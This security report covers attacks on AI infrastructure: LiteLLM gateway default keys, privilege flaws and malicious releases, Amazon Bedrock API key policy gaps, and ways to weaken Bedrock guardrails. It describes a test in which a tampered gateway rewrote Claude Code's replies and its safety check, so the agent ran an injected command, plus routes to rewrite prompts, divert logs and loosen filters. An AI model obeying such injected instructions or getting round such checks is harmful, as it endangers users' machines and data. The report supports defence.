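Several incidents in Google's report did involve escalation. According to The Hacker News, some attackers used their permission to create service account tokens and obtained temporary credentials for more powerful accounts. XM Cyber had found that a token's narrow scope blocked this step on Google's Ray clusters. Other attackers took over employees' cloud accounts and created new access keys, which programs can use without a multi-factor check.

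According to Sugue, one attacker repeatedly created service accounts, used them briefly and deleted them, while watching the victim's billing page to see how much the activity cost. A thief with only a key for calling models could not create these accounts, because that requires permission to create identities. If a company finds unfamiliar service accounts as well as unexpected charges, it should assume the intruder has some administrative rights.

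### Defences that fit each kind of theft

Spending caps limit how much a thief can spend with a stolen API key. OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers let customers set them, according to Okta, and customers can restrict some keys to known network addresses. Neither measure prevents the theft. A cap set too low can also stop a company's own service when demand rises suddenly.

Companies on AWS can use an organisation-wide policy to allow only the models they need. Brucato and Clark recommend this because the policy applies regardless of the caller's permissions. It would have stopped the November 2025 intruder from calling any model not on the list, even as an administrator of the victim's account. Blocking every model in accounts that do not use AI would also protect companies against attackers who try to switch on Bedrock for the first time.

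To stop an intruder like that one from becoming an administrator, Brucato and Clark advise companies to let each user change only specific Lambda functions, and to give each function only the permissions it needs. They also prefer temporary credentials to long-lived keys. A company can find out what an intruder asked a model only if it turned on conversation logging before the attack.

The most promising remedy for stolen session tokens is to tie each token to the device that received it, much as Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend for access tokens. Google has added support for this to Chrome, as The Hacker News notes in *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026), but each website also has to support it, and Okta describes adoption as at an early stage. Until an AI service supports it, a company can shorten its administrators' sessions and require them to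 sign in again before they create an access key or change a guardrail.

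## LiteLLM gateways: an example administrator key left in place

LiteLLM is an open-source AI gateway, a program that passes an organisation's requests to its model providers. In February 2026, the security company Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM servers on the public internet, and nearly one in ten accepted the example administrator key from LiteLLM's setup guide. Anyone who had read the guide could take control of a server that accepted the key, without stealing credentials or escalating privileges. Other flaws disclosed in 2026 let ordinary LiteLLM users become administrators, and attackers twice published versions of the software that stole credentials.

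### What an AI gateway does

A company that uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has API keys for each provider. A gateway lets it store those keys on a single server instead of copying them to every application that calls a model. The applications send their requests to the gateway, which checks each one, adds the right provider key and forwards it. LiteLLM can do this for more than 100 providers, according to *Off Guard*, Wiz's account of its research (Shriki, 2026).

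The gateway issues its own keys, called virtual keys, to users and applications. An administrator can give each key a budget and a list of permitted models, and can apply guardrails to the traffic. If a developer leaks a virtual key, whoever finds it can spend only what is left of its budget, and the administrator can cancel it without affecting other users' keys.

The master key has no such limits. It is effectively an administrator account, and it also turns on authentication, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026). Before version 1.82.0, a gateway that started without a master key treated every request as an administrator's.

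| What the gateway holds | What someone with the master key could do |
|---|---|
| Provider keys | Run models at the company's expense |
| Prompts and replies | Read source code, customer data and pasted passwords |
| Guardrails | Weaken or replace the filters for every user |
| Users, roles and virtual keys | Create new administrators and raise budgets |
| Connections to internal tools | Query databases or read code repositories |

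An intruder who controls the server can also change the model replies that users receive. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a test in which researchers added code to a gateway. The code ran on every request and did not appear in the administration pages. When a developer used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, through this gateway, the added code replaced the model's reply with an instruction to run a command. Claude Code first sent a model a query to check whether the action was safe, but the query went through the same gateway, and the added code altered it too. Claude Code then ran the command on the developer's computer.

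The researchers used a software flaw to take control of the server, but an administrator may not need one. In version 1.88.0, LiteLLM still let administrators start programs on the server as part of its support for outside tools. Obsidian Security considers this a trade-off rather than a bug, and advises companies to treat every LiteLLM administrator as having access to the whole machine.

### Wiz's scan

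Wiz located the gateways through Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, and checked whether each accepted the example key. It published the results on 9 September:

| Result | Gateways | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No master key set, so any key worked | 191 | 6.2% |
| Example key still in place | 103 | 3.4% |
| **Total that accepted the example key** | **294** | **9.6%** |

About two thirds of the exposed gateways therefore had no key. The change in version 1.82.0 protects them once their operators install it, but removing the example key from the setup guide would not have.

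A researcher who tries the key on a stranger's gateway gains administrator rights over it if the gateway accepts the key. The 9.6% figure shows only that the gateways accepted the key. Wiz separately tested what an administrator could do next. The Hacker News knew of no reports of anyone using the method to take cloud credentials from a real deployment.

The sample leaves out gateways on private networks, whose operators may have chosen keys more carefully, or less carefully because they relied on the network for protection. According to Wiz's own data, about a third of cloud environments contain LiteLLM, so the 3,074 gateways sampled are probably a small and unusual part of the total. Some of the 294 may also have been test systems with nothing worth stealing. A second scan in August found more than 85,000 gateways, but Wiz believes most were test systems or decoys for attackers, so it is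 unclear whether the share has fallen since February.

Attackers look for such gateways. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* describes about 3,900 requests from 73 internet addresses to LiteLLM's administrative functions. Some senders tried common default keys, including the one in the guide, and others sent no key.

### From the gateway to the cloud account

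Stolen provider keys are enough for the kind of resale that Storm-2139 ran. Wiz wanted to know whether the master key could also give access to the cloud account around the gateway, and in its tests it did:

1. The attacker uses the master key to create a route that forwards requests to an address of the attacker's choice.
2. The attacker chooses the address of the machine's metadata service.
3. The gateway forwards the request and returns the machine's cloud credentials to the attacker.

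A newer version of Amazon's metadata service requires extra headers on each request, which makes this kind of forwarding harder. This requirement did not help here, because LiteLLM lets callers specify headers to forward.

The attacker can then act outside the gateway with the permissions of every provider key stored on it and of the cloud identity attached to its machine.

A gateway that calls models on Amazon Bedrock needs little more than permission to call them. If its operator has attached a role with full Bedrock access, the attacker can also delete the company's Bedrock guardrails, unless another policy forbids it.

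LiteLLM's maintainers have not changed the forwarding feature because their threat model treats administrators as trusted. Wiz accepts that the feature arguably works as intended. They disagree more sharply about CVE-2026-59821, a flaw in guardrails that administrators write as Python code. Wiz used it to run code as root inside the gateway's container. The maintainers rated its severity 2.1 out of 10 because the attacker needs a high-privilege account. That rating is fair for a gateway with a secret master key, but anyone could have had such an account on the 294 gateways in Wiz's scan.

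### How ordinary users could become administrators

LiteLLM uses role-based access control, and its default role lets a user call models and create virtual keys. A key can carry a list of the functions it allows. Obsidian Security found that this list, which should only restrict the key owner's access, could expand it.

LiteLLM checked each request twice. It first asked whether the user's role or the key's list allowed the function, and then whether the function was on the list. If R is the set of functions the role allows and A is the list on the key, the key should have been able to call R ∩ A. For any key with a list, it could in fact call

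(R ∪ A) ∩ A = A

The user's role made no difference. LiteLLM also let users put any list on their own keys, so an ordinary user could create a key for every administrative function.

A user with such a key could exploit a second flaw. LiteLLM let users edit their own account records but did not restrict which fields they could change, so they could set their own role to administrator. Managers of a single organisation on the gateway did not need the first flaw, because their role already gave them access to the editing function.

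A third flaw required only a read-only account. The function for changing the gateway's configuration did not check that the caller was an administrator, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026). Woollacott (2026), in *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, reports that an attacker could use the flaw to read files on the server and lock out the real administrator by replacing their credentials.

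| Flaw | Missing check | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-47101 | Whether the user's role allowed the functions listed on a new key | 1.83.14 |
| CVE-2026-47102 | Whether the user could change the role field | 1.83.10 |
| CVE-2026-35029 | Whether the caller was an administrator | 1.83.0 |

The maintainers gave the version in the last row. Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, instead gives 1.83.9 for both this flaw and another that let attackers redirect the gateway's requests and capture provider keys. Version 1.83.14 contains the fixes for all four flaws.

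Attackers could exploit two LiteLLM flaws without an account. In versions from 1.81.16 until 1.83.7, an outsider could read the gateway's database by sending a specially written key, according to Bitsight's *CVE-2026-42208 Details*. The other flaw, CVE-2026-59822, affected the part of LiteLLM that connects models to outside tools. It accepted any token because it treated those it did not recognise as meant for another service. Wiz confirmed this flaw on hundreds of internet-facing gateways and saw attackers exploit it on its decoy servers. Shriki reports that a patch is available.

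### The malicious release of March 2026

A company with a well-chosen master key could still lose its credentials by installing a tampered copy of LiteLLM. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two tampered versions on the Python Package Index (PyPI), where developers download Python software.

The attackers, known as TeamPCP, had first tampered with Trivy, a security scanner. LiteLLM's build process downloaded Trivy without specifying a version and so ran the tampered one, according to Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*. The scanner sent the attackers the token that LiteLLM used to publish its releases.

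Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* dates the first malicious version, 1.82.7, to 10:39 UTC and the second, 1.82.8, to 10:52. Researchers at FutureSearch noticed the attack at 11:48 because a bug in the malware made it start copies of itself until their system crashed. The versions were available for about two hours before PyPI blocked the project.

The malware collected cloud credentials, keys and the secrets that companies use to build and release software. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the malware might have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. It is not known how many of them had their credentials used by the attackers. Australian police have charged two men who they allege are members of TeamPCP.

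### A second release, through a key nobody cancelled

In October an attacker got into LiteLLM's release process again, this time with a master key. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the maintainers' account:

1. On 27 May, LiteLLM's staff accidentally published the master key of their Agent Platform, a separate tool for running AI agents. They removed the file and noted that they had to cancel the key, but nobody did.
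2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the Agent Platform and copied a GitHub token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation.
3. With that token, the attacker ran code in LiteLLM's build system and collected the tokens of two engineers.
4. On 21 October, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the protections on the release code. The attacker then started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

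LiteLLM required two engineers for a release, a form of separation of duty, but one person with two tokens could satisfy the rule. Normally, an account tied to a physical device in the office had to approve each release. The maintainers had relaxed this requirement earlier that week to publish fixes faster. Wang points out that the attacker could have removed it anyway with the owner's token.

The malicious version, 1.107.0, stayed on PyPI for an hour and three quarters. It also took provider keys from gateways' databases, according to *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (KIberblick, 2026). Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they could use. No organisation had publicly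 confirmed a breach by 26 October, although *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) counted at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed security incidents of some kind that month.

### How the maintainers responded

After the March attack, the maintainers rebuilt their release process, started paying outsiders for finding flaws and hired Veria Labs to audit the gateway. After the October attack, they removed all but one member from their GitHub organisation and began cancelling all their tokens. They also published a frank account of their mistakes within two days.

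The maintainers were slower to fix the flaws that let users become administrators. Obsidian Security reported these on 19 February, along with a way to run code through guardrails. The maintainers restricted the guardrail functions to administrators within five days. But by 1 April they still hadn't answered when the researchers asked whether the report had arrived, and they released the last fixes on 25 April.

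The project's security policy excludes attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as not setting a master key. On 9 September, its setup guide still used the example key, with a comment below it telling operators to replace it with a long random value before any real use. Wiz's scan suggests that a comment is not enough to ensure operators replace the key.

### Replacing the key and limiting what it can reach

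The most reliable way to fix a default secret is to remove it. LiteLLM could generate a random master key during installation and require it at startup. This would have made setup slightly longer but protected all 294 gateways. In the meantime, operators can replace the example key without upgrading.

Applications and ordinary users should have virtual keys with budgets and lists of allowed models, and only the gateway's few administrators should be able to use the master key. Someone who steals an application's key can then make limited use of models but cannot change a guardrail. This separation works only if the gateway enforces it, so operators also need version 1.83.14 or later, except 1.107.0. Palmer relays advice from the security company Check Point to confirm that the restrictions on users with limited roles are enforced.

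Operators should also keep the management interface off the public internet. If customers' applications must call the gateway from outside, the operator can expose only the functions for calling models. An outsider with the example key could then no longer create a forwarding route, although an employee on the company's network still could. Giving the gateway's machine a cloud role with few permissions would limit the damage either attacker could do.

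If an intruder may have had administrator access, the company has to change the master key first, then replace every provider key and tool credential on the gateway and check for administrators, guardrails and added code that it does not recognise. Anyone who ran one of the malicious versions should replace every credential that the affected computer could reach, even if that computer did not run a gateway.

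## Amazon Bedrock API keys: testing an organisation-wide ban

For about seven weeks from December 2025, AWS did not fully enforce organisation-wide bans on part of Bedrock for requests made with a long-term API key. *Cracks in the Bedrock*, published by the cloud security software vendor Sonrai Security, describes how one of the company's researchers found the gap by trying each forbidden action in several ways. AWS closed it within ten days of the report. These keys still pose a broader problem, because making a long-term key in the usual way also creates a user account that can delete guardrails and that remains after the key is gone.

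### Two kinds of key

A program usually proves its identity to AWS by using a secret to compute a new signature for each request, without sending the secret. With a Bedrock API key, the program sends the key in every request, so the key is a bearer token.

AWS introduced the keys in July 2025. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces API keys to streamline development in GovCloud regions* (2026) presents them as a quick way for developers to get credentials without setting up identities and policies by hand. They also suit packaged software that accepts only a fixed key. The two kinds of key look similar in the AWS web console but work differently.

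A developer generates a short-term key on their own computer from their current session's credentials. The key lasts for 12 hours or until the session ends, whichever comes first. According to AWS's *Securing Amazon Bedrock API keys*, CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, does not record the key's creation because the computer makes the key without contacting AWS. For the same reason, an administrator can block the use of short-term keys but not their creation.

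A long-term key can last from one day to forever. A sample log entry in AWS's guidance shows one that expires in 2125. When a developer creates a long-term key in the Bedrock console, AWS takes three steps:

1. It creates a new user whose name begins with "BedrockAPIKey-".
2. It attaches a ready-made policy called AmazonBedrockLimitedAccess to that user.
3. It issues a key that acts as that user.

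The developer needs permission for each step. An administrator can also create a long-term key for an existing user, and the key then has that user's permissions.

Either kind of key works only with Bedrock. If u is the identity behind the key and B is the set of actions that Bedrock accepts with a key, whoever holds the key can perform

permissions(u) ∩ B

For a short-term key, u is the person who created it. *Bedrock's New API Keys*, by the cloud security scanner company Prowler, warns that an administrator who generates a short-term key has in effect created a temporary administrator token, which is correct within Bedrock. For a long-term key created in the console, u is the new user, so the key's permissions depend on the policy that AWS attaches to that user.

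Wiz's *A new type of long-lived key on AWS* reports that people had accidentally published long-term keys in public GitHub code within two weeks of the launch. Anyone who finds a key can read the account number and username from it. Since 1 August 2025, AWS has scanned public GitHub code for these keys, restricted the user behind any it finds and notified the customer. The scanning doesn't cover keys that leak elsewhere, such as in a private chat or on an infected laptop.

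### What "limited access" includes

Wiz found that the AmazonBedrockLimitedAccess policy granted more than half of Bedrock's permissions, including those to create and delete guardrails. Most programs that use a key only need to call models. BeyondTrust's *The AWS Bedrock API keys security toolkit* (2026) counts 48 actions in the policy and calls it "effectively administrative".

The policy's text supports Wiz but only partly supports BeyondTrust. AWS's *AmazonBedrockLimitedAccess* gives version 8, which dates from 9 April 2026 and does have 48 entries for Bedrock. Four of these are patterns that cover every permission beginning with "Get" or "List", so the true number of permissions is higher. The policy lets its holder:

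- call any model, and subscribe to other companies' models through Bedrock
- create, update and delete guardrails
- delete custom and imported models

But it gives no permission to change conversation logging, edit agents or stored prompts, access files in storage buckets, or create users or credentials. A thief with one of these keys could therefore remove a guardrail but not turn off logging of the conversations that followed.

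Prowler's researcher confirmed that AWS accepts a Bedrock key for this kind of change by deleting a test guardrail with no other credentials. The default policy already includes permission to delete guardrails, so Prowler is too generous in calling it a secure starting point and placing the danger with developers who replace it with full Bedrock access. Prowler's scanner check looks for policies that grant administrator rights or every Bedrock action, so it would probably pass a key that has only the default policy.

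AWS maintains the policy, so customers cannot edit it. AWS states that its services sometimes add permissions to such policies and do not remove them, so the guardrail permissions will probably stay. An addition applies immediately to every user who has the policy. Around December 2025, AWS added permissions for Bedrock Mantle, a new part of Bedrock. Someone who had created a key in July to try out one model could then use that key on Mantle, which had not existed in July.

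### From a model key to lasting cloud access

When a long-term key expires or somebody deletes it, the user account behind it remains, with the policy still attached. BeyondTrust calls these accounts "phantom users" because many organisations don't know they have them, and notes that AWS never removes them automatically.

The new user starts with no password or ordinary AWS access key, but someone with permission to manage users can add either one. *AWS IAM Credentials Added to a Bedrock API Key Phantom User*, which documents a detection rule from the security monitoring software company Elastic, states that no legitimate workflow adds either one.

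An intruder with an access key can do everything in permissions(u), without the restriction to B. The access key also keeps working after the company cancels the Bedrock key, so a security team that responds to a leak by deleting the Bedrock key could believe the incident is over while the intruder is still signing in as the same user.

How much the intruder gains depends on the user's other permissions. The default policy does not grant access to storage buckets or stored secrets, although BeyondTrust writes that an intruder could move on to both. With that policy alone, the access key adds only the ability to list the account's roles and look up details of its networks and encryption keys. The intruder can do more only if somebody has given the user more rights or the intruder can grant them.

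A thief with only a Bedrock key cannot take this step, because the key does not work outside Bedrock and the policy does not grant the right to create credentials. The method is more useful to an intruder who already controls a stronger account, like the AWS intruder of November 2025, who created access keys for existing users. A user named "BedrockAPIKey-" followed by a few random characters would have been a good choice for that intruder, because it looks as if AWS created it and probably nobody is watching it.

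### How Sonrai tested the ban

Bedrock Mantle lets customers call models through an interface compatible with OpenAI's. Its permissions are separate from those for the rest of Bedrock, but it accepts the same API keys. Sonrai's product relies partly on organisation-wide policies, so in January 2026 the company's researcher wanted to know whether those policies worked on the new service.

The researcher wrote an organisation-wide policy that denied every Mantle permission. Amazon checks permissions in layers, and a denial in any layer should be final. The researcher then signed in as a user with AmazonBedrockLimitedAccess and sent a model the same greeting in three ways. AWS refused the request with an ordinary signature and the one with a short-term key, but the model replied to the one with a long-term key.

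The researcher spent most of an hour checking for a mistake in the set-up, then moved the ban. With the denial in the user's own policy, AWS refused the same long-term key. Repeating the comparison for seven Mantle permissions gave these results:

| Way of signing in | Ban in the user's own policy | Organisation-wide ban |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signature | Blocked, 6 of 6 | Blocked, 6 of 6 |
| Short-term key | Blocked, 7 of 7 | Blocked, 7 of 7 |
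| Long-term key | Blocked, 7 of 7 | **Allowed, 7 of 7** |

Seven permissions, three ways of signing in and two places for the ban make 42 combinations. Two do not apply because a signed request does not need the permission to use a bearer token, which is one of the seven. AWS handled 33 of the remaining 40 combinations correctly and wrongly allowed the other seven.

The researcher could locate the fault because neighbouring cells in the table differ in only one respect. In the right-hand column, only the credential changes. AWS enforced the organisation-wide ban against the other two credentials, so the researcher had written it correctly and attached it in the right place. In the bottom row, only the location of the ban changes. AWS refused the long-term key when the ban was in the user's own policy, so Mantle had identified the key's user and checked that user's permissions. The remaining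 explanation was that Mantle skipped the organisation-wide policy when it received a long-term key.

Let I be the set of actions that the user's own policy allows, and O the set that the organisation-wide policy allows. The long-term key should have given access to I ∩ O, but on Mantle it gave access to I.

Sonrai's researcher also banned model calls on the older Bedrock service in the same way, and there AWS refused both kinds of key. The fault was therefore specific to how Mantle handled long-term keys.

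AWS's error message shows whether an organisation-wide policy or the user's own policy caused the denial. Without that detail, a tester could mistake a refusal caused by something else, such as a missing permission, for proof that the ban worked.

The published results do not cover permissions boundaries, the other way an administrator might have limited the same user. The test also banned everything in Mantle, whereas a real company is more likely to ban particular models. Sonrai assumes a narrower ban would have failed in the same way, which is likely if Mantle did not check the policy at all.

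### How serious the gap was

Suppose that, during those weeks, a company used an organisation-wide policy, which should bind even administrators, to let its staff call only approved models. An employee who could call models on Mantle and create a key for their own account could have used a long-term key to call a forbidden model. An administrator of one account in the organisation could have bypassed the policy in the same way through a newly created user, and so could an intruder who had taken over that administrator's account.

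The seven permissions let someone run, cancel, delete and read model requests, look up models, and use a key. None of them let anyone change a guardrail. Sonrai calls the scope "relatively minor" because few customers used long-term keys and few permissions were involved. That seems fair, especially since Sonrai has a product to sell and so had a reason to exaggerate the scope.

AWS told Sonrai that it had not fully enforced certain organisation-wide policies on Mantle between 4 December 2025 and 26 January 2026. It had identified no affected customers, and customers did not need to do anything. Sonrai's timeline is slightly different:

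| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 January | Sonrai finds the gap and works out its extent |
| 20 January | Sonrai reports it to AWS |
| 29 January | AWS begins to enforce the policies fully, according to Sonrai |
| 4 February | AWS describes the fix to Sonrai |
| 5 February | Sonrai confirms that the bypass no longer works |

The three days between the two end dates matter only to a company that had a ban on Mantle at the time and wants to check its own logs. Its search for requests that used a long-term key should run up to 29 January.

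The flaw is gone, but the testing method can be used on any platform. Nobody could have found the flaw by reading the policy, because the policy was correct, as were the written permissions of Microsoft's Agent ID Administrator role. A customer who tried a signed request, the most obvious test, would have seen AWS refuse the request and concluded that the ban worked.

Test results also go out of date as AWS adds permissions and services. Sonrai tested seven permissions in January, and by July AWS listed 37 for Mantle, including one to change how long the service retains data across a whole account. AWS now offers both kinds of key for a second AI service, Claude Platform on AWS, and attaches a different policy to the users behind them. Sonrai does not expect another gap of this kind soon, but a company that depends on a central ban has good reason to repeat the test when AWS adds a service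 or a new way of signing in.

### Rules that limit long-term keys

AWS recommends temporary credentials wherever possible, then short-term keys, and long-term keys only for software that can use neither. In AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock API keys work*, the company recommends long-term keys only for trying Bedrock out. An organisation can enforce this advice with central rules:

| Organisation-wide rule | What it stops | What it leaves |
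|---|---|---|
| No creating long-term keys | New keys, for new or existing users | Keys that already exist |
| No using long-term keys | Old and new keys | The users behind them, and any access keys they have |
| No long-term key valid for more than 90 days | New keys that never expire | A thief's use of a key until it expires |
| No access keys or passwords for "BedrockAPIKey-" users | The step from a model key to general cloud access | Credentials that somebody has already added |

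The first two rules work best together. During the gap, the second rule would have failed on Mantle, because the permission to use a key was one of the seven permissions that AWS did not enforce. The first rule should still have worked, because creating a key is a separate request to Amazon's identity system, but it would not have stopped anyone from using older keys.

The second rule has to cover both parts of Bedrock, the older service and Mantle. Each has its own permission for using a key, and an administrator must deny both, according to AWS's *Control permissions for generating and using Amazon Bedrock API keys*. The advice that Wiz and AWS published in 2025 named only the older service's permission, because Mantle did not yet exist. AWS updated its guidance on 1 July 2026, according to its security blog. A company that copied the original rule and never updated it may still accept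 long-term keys on Mantle.

The 90-day rule became possible on 4 September 2025, when AWS (2025) added conditions that let administrators restrict a key's lifetime, type and service. The service condition is also useful in the first rule, because a ban on creating long-term keys would otherwise block similar credentials for two unrelated AWS services, a code store and a database. A ban that uses this condition applies only to the services the administrator names, so one that names only Bedrock may not cover keys for Claude Platform.

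Elastic and BeyondTrust both recommend the fourth rule. It should cause little disruption, since nobody normally needs to add a password to one of these accounts. But the rule matches the accounts by name, so it does not protect an existing user if an administrator has attached a Bedrock key to that user.

Wiz suggests a broader alternative: banning the creation of users and having people and programs sign in through roles. Companies that had done this before July 2025 were protected against new long-term keys created in the console as soon as AWS launched them. None of these rules applies to the organisation's management account, so keys there need a separate check.

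Some companies will still need a long-term key for software they cannot change. They can give the key an expiry date and create it for a user who is allowed to call only the required models. If somebody has already created the key in the console, AWS's *Modify permissions for long-term and short-term Amazon Bedrock API keys* advises removing the default policy, AmazonBedrockLimitedAccess, before setting narrower permissions. A user's permissions add up across policies, so adding a narrower policy without removing the default one would restrict nothing.

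Existing accounts need cleaning up by hand or with a tool. BeyondTrust's free toolkit lists the phantom users in an account and sorts them by whether they have a working Bedrock key, an access key or no credentials. A company can delete the users with no credentials without interrupting any program. It should investigate the users with access keys first, because somebody must have added those keys deliberately.

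## Amazon Bedrock guardrails: who can weaken the safety settings

In March 2026, XM Cyber described eight ways to misuse ordinary permissions on Amazon Bedrock. Someone with the right permission can loosen a guardrail, redirect conversation logs or rewrite an agent's instructions, and AWS will treat the change as routine. Since April, AWS has let organisations enforce a guardrail from their management account, so that each account's own administrators can't change it. This protects the guardrail's filters but not the prompts, agents or logs.

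### How a guardrail reaches a model call

A guardrail can combine six kinds of filter, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Content filters detect categories such as hate, violence and attempts to manipulate the model, and the customer sets the strength of each. Three others block chosen topics, block chosen words, and block or mask personal information. The fifth checks a model's answer against source documents, and the sixth checks it against logical rules.

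The customer edits a working draft and then creates a numbered version, a snapshot that later edits to the draft do not change. An application names the guardrail and the version in its request to the model. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes what happens next:

1. Bedrock checks the input against all the filters at once.
2. If a filter finds a violation, the user gets a preset message instead of the model's answer.
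3. Otherwise, Bedrock checks the model's answer in the same way.
4. Depending on the result and the settings, it returns the answer unchanged, masks parts of it or replaces it with a preset message.

Numbered versions limit what an intruder can do with permission to edit a guardrail. If the application uses the working draft, a weaker filter takes effect at once. If it uses version 4, the intruder must also create version 5 and get the application to use it. However, according to AWS's *Deploy your guardrail*, access policies apply to all of a guardrail's versions, so an administrator cannot write one that protects only version 4.

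By default, Bedrock filters a direct model call only if the request names a guardrail, so anyone who can call a model can leave the guardrail out. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) introduced a condition that lets an access policy reject requests that do not use a particular guardrail. This stops callers from skipping the filter, but someone who can edit the guardrail can still weaken it. Parizer and Peleg (2026), in *Novel Bedrock Attack Techniques*, recommend the condition for production systems because overly broad policies can let a permissive guardrail from another account be used in place of the intended one.

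### Eight routes through ordinary permissions

Eli Shparaga of XM Cyber, who also co-wrote the company's study of Vertex AI, described the eight routes in a partner article for The Hacker News. Each route starts from a permission that somebody has granted, not a software flaw, so AWS has nothing to patch. XM Cyber sells software for finding attack paths, and the article advises companies to map them.

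| What the attacker alters or reaches | Routes | Permission that is enough | What changes for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | 1 | Update or delete a guardrail | Filters let through content they used to block |
| Invocation logs | 1 | Change the logging settings, or read or delete stored logs | Nothing visible, but the attacker may receive their prompts |
| Managed prompts | 1 | Update a stored prompt | Answers follow the attacker's instructions |
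| Agents and flows | 3 | Update an agent, a flow or a function that an agent calls | Agents may act for the attacker or send data elsewhere |
| Connected data | 2 | Read the source files or the credentials that protect them | Nothing at first |

An attacker could lower the strength of a filter or remove a forbidden topic. Most users would not notice, because they only see a guardrail when it blocks something. Shparaga does not discuss numbered versions of a guardrail, which make this attack harder if the application uses one. Deleting a guardrail is likely to be noticed, since an application that refers to a missing guardrail would probably get errors instead of unfiltered answers. An attacker is least likely to be noticed when targeting an application that still uses the working draft.

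Invocation logs record the prompts and replies of model calls. An attacker with permission to change the logging settings can send all future records to their own storage bucket. Users get the same answers as before, so the company might notice only when somebody looks for recent records and finds none. An attacker can also delete existing records, which requires only permission to delete files or log streams. Those permissions belong to AWS's storage and monitoring services, so a review of Bedrock permissions would miss them. An attacker who can already read the company's bucket can read the logged prompts and replies without changing any settings.

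Customers have to turn on Bedrock's logging of model interactions, and the victim of the November 2025 intrusion had not. Shparaga writes that Bedrock logs every interaction, but some calls have been missing even with logging on and without any tampering. In a support forum thread, *Bedrock Mantle Endpoint Activity Missing from CloudWatch Model Invocation Logs*, a customer reported this for calls through Bedrock Mantle, and AWS replied in about spring 2026 that it was expected. CloudTrail should still record that the calls took place, but a company would not have the conversations. AWS may have changed this since.

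Bedrock's managed prompts are templates stored centrally so that several applications can share them. An attacker who can update a template could tell the model to add a link to a malicious website to every answer, or to ignore earlier instructions about personal data. The new prompt can take effect without a new release of the application, so the company's release checks would not catch the change. A company that keeps system prompts in its own database, as McKinsey did for its assistant Lilli, has to protect that database in the same way.

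**Agents and flows.** The most direct of these three routes is to rewrite an agent's basic instructions. With one further permission, the attacker can also attach a new tool, which could alter a database or create user accounts while the agent appears to work normally.

An attacker can also replace the code of a Lambda function that the agent calls, or add a tampered software library to the function, without changing the agent's settings. This requires no Bedrock permissions. The AWS intruder of November 2025 also replaced a function's code, but to become an administrator rather than to control an agent.

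The third route is through flows, which are fixed sequences of steps for a task. An attacker can add a step that copies inputs and outputs elsewhere, or change a condition that enforces a business rule, such as a check on whether the user may make a request. They can also replace the flow's encryption key with one they control. If the flow still produces the expected result, nobody has a reason to inspect it.

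**Connected data.** Bedrock can search a company's documents to answer questions, and the last two routes give an attacker access to those documents. In the first, an attacker with access to the source bucket can read the files without using the model, so no guardrail checks what they take. If Bedrock connects to an outside service such as SharePoint, an attacker who can read the stored credentials can also sign in to that service. The second route is through the search index built from the documents. Some companies keep this index with an outside provider, and the credentials for it can give full administrative control.

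Those two routes mostly expose data and do not change rules. But someone who controls a search index could presumably alter what the model retrieves, and therefore its answers to users.

### The case for calling this normal administration

Somebody has to be able to edit a guardrail, so a real administrator who does so has not escalated any privileges. A list of what administrators can do is also little help in estimating how likely an attack is.

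The objection is weaker when the permission belongs to an account that only needs to call a model. Under AWS's sample policies, a customer-service chatbot would only need permission to call a model through a guardrail. If its service account can also manage guardrails, an intruder who takes over the chatbot can change the rules for every other application that uses the same guardrails.

AWS's ready-made policies, such as the default one for long-term Bedrock API keys, make this more likely. Shparaga calls the permissions "low-level" but gives no figure for how many companies grant them too widely. The defaults are good evidence that the problem exists, but not of how common it is.

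No real attacker is publicly known to have altered a Bedrock guardrail. Shparaga describes the eight routes as validated and names no victims. Neither the November 2025 intruder nor Storm-2139 is known to have edited any filter settings. Some companies may have been affected without knowing it, since a company has to check its activity log to find a changed guardrail.

### Enforcing a guardrail from above

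With an enforced guardrail, the caller no longer decides whether the filters apply. AWS released this feature for general use on 3 April 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026). A company can enforce a guardrail in two places:

- In a single account, an administrator selects a guardrail, and Bedrock applies it to model calls from that account.
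- In the organisation's management account, an administrator creates a guardrail and a policy that refers to it, then attaches the policy to the whole organisation, a group of accounts or one account.

Enforcement settings require a numbered version of a guardrail. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) explains that a version stays fixed, so the accounts subject to it cannot modify it. By default, AWS also blocks the deletion of a guardrail while an enforcement setting uses it.

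A request can be subject to an organisation-level guardrail o, an account-level guardrail a and a guardrail r that the application names. If B(g) is the set of content that guardrail g blocks, Bedrock blocks

B(o) ∪ B(a) ∪ B(r)

An application can therefore add restrictions but cannot remove any. If two guardrails contain the same filter at different strengths, the stricter setting applies. Someone who deletes r, or swaps it for a guardrail that blocks nothing, is still subject to everything in B(o) and B(a).

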